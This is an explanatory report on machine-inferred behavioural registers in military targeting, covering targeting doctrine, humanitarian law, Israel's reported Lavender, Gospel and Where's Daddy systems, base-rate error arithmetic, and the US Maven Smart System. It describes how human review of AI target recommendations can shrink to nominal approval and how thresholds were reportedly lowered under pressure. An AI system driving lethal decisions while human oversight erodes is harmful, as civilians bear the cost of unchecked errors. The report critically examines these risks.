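# AI-Built Behavioural Registers in Military Operations: Artillery, Munitions, Patrols and Human Oversight

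## How a target becomes a strike, and the law that applies

For decades, armed forces have used computers to help choose targets, but the software now infers more. It gathers observations of people, vehicles, units and places from drones, satellites, phones and cameras. It then estimates from their behaviour what they probably are, and stores the result as a label or a score. Officers who direct artillery, assign munitions and send out patrols can then work from these labels and scores.

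A behavioural register is a machine-updated store whose entries carry labels or scores inferred from observed behaviour. The phrase is not an established term. Military and academic writers refer to AI decision-support systems, target databases and pattern-of-life analysis, which is the study of the usual movements, contacts and routines of a person or place. A register overlaps with all of these but matches none exactly. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about military AI go wrong when they lump different systems together, and they separate software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. A register can be used for both, because the same entry may provide background on a map or begin a target file. Software of this general type is in routine use. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With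 Focus on Maven* (2026), every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, a digital map platform made by Palantir.

In an invented example, software has spent three weeks logging trucks that arrive after dark at a disused warehouse. Some of the drivers' phones have also been detected near known enemy positions. The software labels the building a probable ammunition store and gives the entry a score of 0.82, which is the model's measure of how well it fits that category. Headquarters has set the threshold for action at 0.75, so an alert goes to an artillery unit and a patrol.

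The artillery staff treat the alert as a lead. They open a file on the building, ask for a drone to look again, check the list of protected sites and, if the evidence holds up, submit the building for legal review and a commander's approval. The guns may fire only after both. The patrol leader sees the same label as a marker on a map, a few hundred metres from that evening's route. She may go round, take more soldiers, stop the trucks and question the drivers, or walk up to the building expecting a fight. No board approves these decisions. NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, leaves close combat outside its procedures and does not restrict lawful self-defence. If a driver reaches for something and a soldier shoots, the label may have helped to cause a death without going through the targeting process.

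### From observation to strike

Militaries describe targeting as a cycle but divide it into different phases. NATO's cycle has six. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing it. Blanchard and Bruun add that in practice the phases repeat, run backwards and sometimes happen at the same time.

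A commander starts by setting objectives. In NATO's case, the member states' council also approves the broad categories of things that forces may target. Sensors and analysts then collect information, and staff locate and identify whatever looks relevant. Under NATO's basic standard, a target file should give the target's identity, location, function, significance and description. A register usually adds most on function. A satellite image can show where the warehouse stands, but a person or a system has to infer what it is for, such as when labelling it a "probable ammunition store".

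The next step is nomination, a proposal to consider a person or object for attack. Blanchard and Bruun report that software already contributes to nomination, for instance by marking someone as a potential target because their pattern of life correlates with those of other suspects. Most writing on AI uses "nomination" for this initial proposal, but NATO puts new entries on a "candidate target list" and keeps its "target nomination list" for targets that have passed a first review.

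That review is called validation. Intelligence staff check that the material in the file is accurate. A board then asks whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are accurate and credible. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations staff, intelligence staff and legal advisers. The board can place the target on the main list or on a restricted list, which limits how or when forces may attack it. Protected sites go on a no-strike list. The question about sources is hard to apply to a behavioural register. A board can ask how an informant came to know something, but if the file holds only a label and a score, it has no comparable question to ask and validates the conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

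In NATO's sequence, staff next work out which lawful means could produce the desired effect and estimate the likely harm to people and property nearby. The commander gives final approval after receiving this analysis. Weapons are considered before approval because the expected civilian harm depends on which one is used. A large shell, for example, would damage a neighbouring house differently from a small guided one. Approved targets go on a prioritised list, which is a formal order to subordinate commands to engage them.

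NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement and warns that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack. It also defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty", based on observation and analysis, that what has been observed is a valid military objective. This covers both function and location. A warehouse that held shells three weeks ago may hold displaced families tonight, and an old score will not reflect that change unless the software has received new information.

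After the strike, staff assess the damage and whether the attack achieved its purpose. Their assessment informs the next round of the cycle and may well be added to the register. If someone records "ammunition store destroyed" without checking what was inside, a mistake can go back into the data as a confirmed success.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Forces do not always have time for the full sequence. In deliberate targeting, staff plan attacks in advance on known, validated targets, to be carried out at a set hour or on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff did not expect, or did not find or select in time for that planning, and it usually falls within the current day's operations. The warehouse, watched for three weeks, is a candidate for deliberate targeting, while a loaded truck leaving it at dawn would fall under dynamic targeting.

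Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap, since an on-call target is planned deliberately but usually engaged dynamically. NATO still expects staff to develop, validate and prioritise an unexpected target before it is attacked, though they have less time to do so. NATO also accepts that a commander may have to take more risk with especially urgent targets.

A register entry also matters more when time is short. In deliberate targeting it is one item in a file that people can add to for weeks, but in dynamic targeting it may be most of what anyone knows. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, illustrates the problem. Software gives a man called Christo a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, which meets the threshold. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated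 posts, Christo's contacts and his movements near a base. The analyst runs short of time, skips the rest and confirms the rating, and command quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Because the story is fiction, it cannot show how often this happens, but it does show how a review can follow every formal step and add almost nothing.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Christo's score comes from a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. Such systems can describe a situation, predict what may happen or recommend an action. Older ones follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input, like a formula for an aircraft's range. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and even their users may find it hard to trace how an input led to an output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze,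 Bode and Zhang, 2024) cautions that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the human role, although in many instances it seems to weaken it.

An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, does not need a person to make the particular decision. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Other states define the term differently, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon does not need AI to count as autonomous; some people classify landmines as autonomous weapons.

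For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person's value as a safeguard depends on whether he or she is in a position to disagree.

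The same equipment can be a decision-support system under one setting and an autonomous weapon under another. The US Patriot air-defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire. It also has an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. Its classification depends on the configuration, the rules of engagement and the orders of the day, so an inspector could not classify a Patriot battery from its hardware and code alone.

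A register can gradually become an autonomous weapon in practice without anyone switching it to an autonomous mode. Blanchard and Bruun argue that this happens if recommendations arrive quickly and operators approve them as a matter of course, leaving the human with only nominal oversight. They present this as the worst case. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, goes further and claims that decision-support systems on today's battlefields already preserve human control in name only. Outsiders can seldom check this claim because it depends on how particular headquarters work. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that it is difficult, without privileged access, to identify the precise role a system played in a given use of force.

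*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes changing the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs weapons without further human intervention, even if it runs only on a server. This has some logic, since the US definition depends on who selects and engages targets and does not mention airframes. But the paper also proposes that the directive cover any software agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is much broader. A register that only lists and scores would fall outside the proposed definition but within this broader category.

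US practice may be changing. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new, unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026. Under the existing doctrine, a human operator initiates each action; the new one would let AI start some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the reported change, because AI can open a target file without firing a weapon.

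Two stock phrases describe the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the system does not attack until a person decides it should. With a human "on the loop", the system can proceed by itself while a person watches and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The labels depend on use as well as design. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each potential target, which puts that person in the loop.

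Both phrases leave out how many decisions targeting involves. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, describes "the loop" as a general stand-in for a decision-making process. In the warehouse case, the commander is in the loop when approving the strike. But the software flagged that building, out of all those in the district, when its score passed 0.75, so a person may never have decided to bring it to the commander's attention. Working out what would make human control real at each of these points is harder than either phrase suggests.

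### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and it applies whether or not software helped choose the target. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools to help them make the judgements IHL requires. They also report wide acceptance that there are limits to how far people may rely on these tools, and that humans remain responsible for the legal determination.

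The main written rules on attacks in international armed conflict are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Several military powers, including the United States and Israel, have never ratified it, but customary law still binds them. Customary rules arise from the general practice of states, where states follow that practice because they regard it as law. They also matter in wars between a state and an armed group, most of which fall outside the Protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross keeps a database of what it considers the customary rules, and Blanchard and Bruun cite it alongside the Protocol's articles for the three principles that bear most directly on targeting.

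Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. The warehouse may be a lawful target if it is an ammunition store, but resembling one does not make it a military objective.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule could therefore prohibit a strike on a real ammunition store beside a full apartment block, at least with the proposed weapon at the proposed time.

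Under the duty to take precautions, forces must take constant care to spare civilians, do what is feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and minimise civilian harm. Using the drone to check the warehouse again is one such precaution.

States interpret some details of these rules differently, and their interpretations change. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, explains that the US Department of Defense revised its manual in July 2023 to adopt a presumption of civilian status and to say more about feasible precautions for verifying targets. This matters a good deal for anyone working from a list of suspects, because under the revised manual the warehouse and the drivers are initially presumed civilian, however the register has labelled them.

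## What a behavioural register contains and how it is made

A behavioural register is a store, so its entries outlast the observations behind them. A machine updates it, and an entry can therefore change overnight without anyone deciding that it should. The software infers the labels and scores from behaviour, which means that no sensor recorded at least one field in each entry.

Armed forces keep other databases that can look much like a behavioural register on a screen. One type, the fixed target database, holds objects or people that staff have identified by other means, and it changes when someone edits it. Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate keeps a list that comes close to this type. *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine and two other newsrooms, reports that the list contains 47,653 Palestinians in Gaza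 whom the directorate considers active in the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalists' sources said the names came from the groups' own documents, which the army had acquired and the journalists could not verify. Such documents can be outdated or wrong, but an analyst who doubts a name can check the document it came from.

A watch list names people an authority is looking for, usually because of something it thinks they did. Jewish News' *Israel reveals secret unit hunting down every 7 October terrorist* reports that an Israeli unit called Nili built a database of thousands of names after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, using the attackers' own footage, interrogations, facial recognition and some AI. That evidence largely concerns a past event rather than a resemblance to other people.

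A biometric register stores faces, fingerprints or similar traits. A soldier might use one to check that a traveller is the person on an identity card. According to an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, facial recognition can only identify someone or verify an identity. Poor light, movement and odd camera angles make false matches more likely. A match does not show what the person does, but it can attach a stranger's face to a label from another database.

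A map of live sightings shows where things are now. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a system that the Israeli military used to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. The system tracked more than a million phones and coloured each of 620 blocks by how much of its population had left. The map would become a register if software kept each phone's movements for weeks and inferred from them what sort of person the owner was.

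Some registers follow people whom intelligence staff already know. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a new, classified Israeli AI platform that searches hacked street cameras, payment platforms and other sources for clues to the lives and movements of Iran's leaders. The software looks for their routines. Other registers search a whole population for people whom nobody has yet suspected, and those people become suspects because of what the software infers about them.

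### How an entry comes about

The best-documented register of this searching type is Lavender, which Abraham (2024) described in *‘Lavender’* from interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military denies that Lavender works as they say, but theirs is the fullest account available of how such a score is produced. The same steps can be applied to one of the drivers from the invented warehouse.

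The driver has an entry because the warehouse was already under watch, whereas a man doing the same work in a town without drones would have none. Someone chose where to look, whose calls to intercept and how long to keep the recordings, and those choices affect every later number. Sources told Abraham that Lavender's data covered most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, but even with near-total collection, people still have to decide what counts as suspicious. Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of a Washington Post report, an internal audit found that Israeli software could not tell conversations using this code from ones about fruit.

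The software must then work out which records belong to the same person. If a phone has been near enemy positions and the driver was once seen holding it, the software links the phone to the driver. One officer told Abraham that people in Gaza changed phones all the time, lost them or gave them to a friend or a wife. Lavender also flagged residents who shared a name and nickname with an operative. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that most of its mistakes came from phones that a Hamas member had handed to a son, a brother or "just a random man". Someone has to decide how strong a link must be before the software accepts it, and how soon it expires. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the records behind it were joined correctly.

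The software uses the joined records to compute features, the measurable characteristics that a model uses. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then commander of the Israeli signals-intelligence unit 8200, gives examples for a "target machine" much like Lavender: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Sariel writes that people choose the first features and the machine later derives more from the data. Outsiders cannot know which features Lavender used, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. Features like these can become less useful when circumstances change. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave, and a change of address could then hardly have distinguished militants from anyone else.

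A model needs examples to learn how to turn features into a score. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes it was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The model learns from a list of known members and a much larger unlabelled population. Most of the unlabelled people are civilians, but some are undiscovered members, so the model has no confirmed civilians to learn from.

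That creates a gap between what the model can learn and what a commander wants to know. From such data it can estimate how likely a person with certain features is to be *on the list*. The chance that the person is *a member* is a different quantity. If the known members are a fair sample of all members, the two are related simply:

chance of being a member = chance of being on the list ÷ share of all members already on the list

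Suppose the driver's features give him a 30% chance of being on the list. If the list contains three-quarters of all members, his chance of being a member is 40%. If it contains half, the chance is 60%. That share depends on how many members remain undiscovered, so someone has to assume or estimate it. The fair-sample condition is also doubtful, because the known members are those whom surveillance detected, and the model will be best at finding more people like them.

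People also decided who belonged on the list. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. A rescue worker's calls may be quite unlike a fighter's, but a model trained to treat them as a sign of membership will search for similar calls across the whole population.

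Lavender's scores reportedly ran from 1 to 100. The officer who gave the lecture described them as a ranking: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A ranking orders people by how closely they resemble members, but even a good one doesn't show how many of those near the top are members. A score of 82 can be treated as an 82% probability of membership only after checking many people with that score and finding that about 82 in every hundred are members, a test that statisticians call calibration. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israeli target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80%. That would mean accepting one error in five only if the scores were calibrated.

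The threshold is the choice most openly made by people. Had headquarters set the cut-off at 0.85 instead of 0.75, the warehouse would have drawn no alert. In Gaza, B. said, commanders kept demanding more targets, and on days when they ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold". If B. is right, a man whose score was just under the threshold one day could become a target the next without having done anything new. The pressure for more targets may have come from the top. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved.

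Entries then have to be updated, and some should be deleted. Someone sets how quickly an old sighting loses weight and who may delete a name. Stale entries are themselves a source of error. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say that they regularly update Lavender's database and verify its data, but they do not explain in that account how a name is removed. One of the officers asked whether a man who had left Hamas still counted as an operative. He would still count if the model treated past contact as permanent evidence.

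### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a register covers 1,000,000 people, of whom 2% belong to an armed group. If the model correctly flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 18,000 members and 49,000 people who are not members.

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
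| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 people it flags, 18,000 are members, which is about 27%. Nearly three out of four are not. The reason is that non-members outnumber members by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more people than a high success rate among members. In general, if *p* is the base rate (the share of the population who are members), *h* the share of members that the model finds and *f* the share of non-members it wrongly flags, then

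share of flagged people who are members = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the same model, about 82% of the flagged people would be members at a base rate of 20%, and about 8% at a base rate of 0.5%. For 90% of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 2%, the model could wrongly flag at most one non-member in 490.

The same table yields several valid accuracy figures. The model finds 90% of members, and its overall accuracy, the share of all people it classifies correctly, is 94.9%. About 27% of the people it flags are members, and this is the figure that matters to a person on the list. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure, since a model that flagged nobody would score 98%.

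The 2% base rate is realistic, since the 47,653 names in the Israeli intelligence database come to about 2.1% of Gaza's 2.3 million people. But the rate depends partly on which population one chooses to count. Adult men are roughly a quarter of the population, and the same names would make up about 8% of them. With the same error rates, that would raise the share of correct flags to around 61%.

According to Abraham, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had already selected, and found the system right about 90% of the time. Unlike the 90% in the example, this reported figure measures how many of the selections were correct, so it would be wrong to apply the base-rate calculation to it and conclude that only a quarter of Lavender's list were militants. If the sample was sound and its result held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000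 people whom Lavender marked at its peak were wrongly marked. That would require the system to have wrongly flagged only about one non-member in 600. This is a demanding standard, though perhaps less so than it sounds, because much of the population are small children, whom no model should confuse with fighters.

There is reason to doubt that the 90% applied to the whole list. If the ranking worked at all, people below the old cut-off were less likely to be members than those above it, so the list became less accurate each time the threshold was lowered. In a hypothetical case, if a list of 20,000 people is 90% accurate and a lower threshold adds 17,000 people, only 60% of them members, the resulting list of 37,000 is about 76% accurate.

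The result also depends on what the checkers counted as right. The article describes the sample in one place as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but in another it treats the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll is affiliated with Hamas but may well not belong to its military wing. If 15 of every 100 people in the sample were employees of that sort, the same model and sample would give 90% under the broad definition and 75% under the narrow one.

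### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy

The sources told Abraham that before this war the army treated only senior commanders as "human targets" whom it could kill at home. There were a few dozen, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence on each. After 7 October the army extended the category to every operative of Hamas's military wing. Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, and analysts could not work through tens of thousands of people by hand.

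About two weeks into the war, after the sample check, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists of names without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone. For suspected junior militants, the remaining check was to listen for whether the target was a man, on the reasoning that the armed wings have no women, so a female voice meant a mistake. This could catch a phone that had passed to a man's wife, but not one that had passed to his brother. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. said, adding that he did dozens a day. He also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

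The military rejected this account from the beginning. In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), a statement published by The Guardian, it said it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It added that a human analyst must always identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and nobody may rely solely on a person's inclusion in the database.

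Much of the military's account is compatible with what the officers said, because it mostly describes procedures while they mostly describe what happened on their shifts. A list of scored suspects is not a list of confirmed operatives, and officers under pressure can skip an independent examination that the rules require. The military's denial of any prediction is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which a serving officer described a machine that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. The denial could be literally true if that machine is separate from Lavender, but then the military would have a predictive tool under another name.

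The sources' dates are also hard to reconcile. One officer, E., said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Yet the blanket approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks in, and another source placed the expansion to "tens of thousands" some weeks after that. Abraham does not say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so the figure cannot be taken as a count of strikes or deaths.

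The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, deals with buildings and other structures. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, says its outputs include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The organisation thinks the Gospel probably learns in the same way as Lavender, but says that less is known about it. The military was at first fairly open about the system, saying in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that it used AI to select many targets in real time and that the Gospel helped to reduce civilian casualties. The IDF now describe the Gospel more modestly, as a tool that suggests which physical objects an analyst should research, a description that leaves the selection to the analyst.

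Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people the army has already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Strictly speaking, it is not a register, since it infers nothing about who a person is. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details, and the IDF's published account covers only Habsora and Lavender. One officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the pace of attacks had dropped. Another recalled an alert at 8 p.m. and a strike at 3 a.m., by which time the man had moved elsewhere and two other families were in the building.

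Research and reporting since 2025 have added witnesses and context, but little that an outsider could use to audit the systems. IEMed (2025) follows the original reports in describing the Gospel as a system for fixed targets and Lavender as one for people, and lists a low threshold and a high tolerance for error among the concerns that others have raised. The intelligence database matters more, because it shows that the army also had a list built from documents. Its 47,653 names are reportedly a roll of members, while Lavender's 37,000 are the output of a model at one setting, and nobody has published how far the two lists overlap. The same investigation found that the army's Southern Command had estimated, without a list of names, that about 17,000 militants had been killed, while the database, which counts person by person, had about 8,900 in May 2025. The army at first did not dispute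 the database figures, but three weeks later called them incorrect. If two offices of the same army can differ that much in counting dead militants, the label "militant" is a weak basis for training a model to identify living ones.

In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's term for expected civilian deaths, presented testimony from 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, according to its directors in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’*. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) quotes one officer in the film as speaking of "mass killing on an industrial scale". Many more people testify in the film than the six who did in 2024, but the two sets of testimony are not fully independent, because Yuval Abraham, who wrote the Lavender investigation, co-directed the film. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026),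 an interview from the same month, the researchers Woodcock and Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender unlawful. That conclusion depends partly on which account of Lavender's use is right.

Ben Daniel thinks the argument over error rates misses the main point. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, and in Daniel's view a more accurate register would have justified more strikes. The military, by contrast, said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Both could be partly right, since a tool can reduce the harm per strike and increase the number of strikes.

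The IDF updated its account in October 2026 and still calls the central claims completely false. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published nine months into the war, cautioned that nobody could fully check the reports without access to the systems, which is still true. Fairly ordinary records would settle most of the dispute, namely the threshold in force on a given day and a log of what the analyst opened between the alert and the approval.

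## Directing artillery and assigning munitions

Before a battery fires on the warehouse, someone has to establish where the building is and what it is, and choose a weapon. Software can help with all three tasks, which news reports tend to group together as AI targeting. The position can come from a map or a radar, and the choice of weapon depends largely on range, stocks and what is nearby. Only the claim that the building is an ammunition store needs to rest on behaviour. If that claim is wrong, the battery may destroy the wrong building even if its aim is good and the weapon is well chosen.

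India's army has used AI to forecast weather for its artillery, a task that doesn't involve analysing behaviour. During the four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, an app provided forecasts up to 72 hours ahead for areas inside Pakistan. Lieutenant General Sahni, quoted in Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), said the forecasts helped artillery to engage precisely at long range. According to The Tribune, they reached 200 km across the border and covered wind speed and direction, which affect the path of a missile or shell. A bad forecast can still kill bystanders by sending a shell astray, but forecasting doesn't involve identifying who or what is at the target, and anyone can check a forecast against the actual weather.

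The same army built another application that does depend on behaviour. Its model combined live information with about 26 years of data, including where individual pieces of Pakistani equipment had moved and which units they had served with, to predict where a given gun or missile unit would be. Sahni put its accuracy at 94%. That figure means little without a distance, because a prediction accurate to within 50 metres could be used to aim a shell, but an error of five kilometres would make it useful only for directing a search. The case also shows that a target's location can itself be inferred from behaviour if the target moves and nobody has seen it recently.

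### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System helps users locate targets, identify them and choose weapons on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 after drones had for years recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner.

Much of what Maven does is data fusion, which means combining information from many sources into one picture. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Fusion of this kind needs little inference. Putting a radar track and a satellite photograph on the same map makes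 neither more reliable, but if the software merges them into one object, it infers that they show the same thing.

Next, computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. These models go by an object's appearance, so a box around a truck is not yet an entry in a behavioural register. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that large language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. In the warehouse example, a language model would turn a series of boxes marked "truck" into the label "probable ammunition store".

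A user can then select a detection and turn it into a proposed target. The system lists and ranks nearby aircraft or other weapons and lets the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike and watch the result without leaving the platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that people previously had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems; *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives his count as "six, eight, ten". The copying wasted time and must have introduced errors, but it also put each detection in front of several people, any of whom might have noticed that something was wrong.

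The language models let staff ask questions in ordinary English, request possible courses of action and search uploaded documents. Another tool helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Anthropic's Claude has supplied these functions, and press reports say the military used it through Maven in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate without a supporting measurement. The main difficulty with using a language model here is that its summary can combine a measured position, an inferred label and a recommended weapon in one fluent paragraph, and the reader may not notice which of them is a guess.

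The model behind the tool can also change. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked the designation in August 2026. Other companies have agreed to supply models for classified networks. A different model may summarise the same detections differently, so test results from the old model would not apply to it.

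Maven's use has grown quickly. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

### Twenty staff and a thousand targets

Much of Maven's reputation rests on a staffing comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched an exercise in June 2023. They reported that the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice, had shown that it could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

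This is a count of the staff needed for a given level of performance, not an error rate. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, whereas the corps was running exercises that began with simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets. The 20 people counted are those in the cell, not the staff of the 21 or more companies that helped develop the software.

Later accounts state the claim more firmly but disagree on the date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that 20 people "accomplished" in 2022 what had taken 2,000, while CSIS dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Even if the true ratio were one to ten instead of one to a hundred, the saving would be large. Army leaders hoped to go further and reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 people could give each decision 72 seconds of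 one person's time.

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign, citing information from US Central Command, which ran the campaign. The figure includes all targets hit, regardless of how staff found them. CSIS says that Maven helped with these strikes and calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. His comparison suggests a much smaller change than CSIS's, and both can be true only if they use different baselines or count different things.

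A first-day total also depends on preparation. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) attribute the scale of the strikes to decades of collected data. Cooper put the total by 11 March, the twelfth day, at more than 5,500 targets, or about 400 a day after the first day. A fall of that size would be expected if the military began with a long list prepared in peacetime, but it could also have other explanations, such as a shortage of remaining targets. Software can help build and maintain such a list, but that is different from finding 1,000 new targets in a day.

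The total also does not show how many targets were what the staff believed them to be. A school in Minab, where a US strike reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, would count as a target hit. Cooper said that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not say which tools. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* concludes that it remains unclear how much human oversight there was of the AI functions used in Iran.

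### Shared maps in Ukraine and Europe

Ukraine's forces have digital systems that help one unit strike what another has seen, and some of them need no AI. In a November 2025 interview with the Guardian, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, described "Uber targeting", in which a soldier drops a pin on a map, much as a passenger orders a taxi, and a drone from another unit strikes there. The newspaper's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* also reports on AI that recommends targets. A recommended target and a soldier's pin could look identical on a commander's map, although only the pin marks something a person saw.

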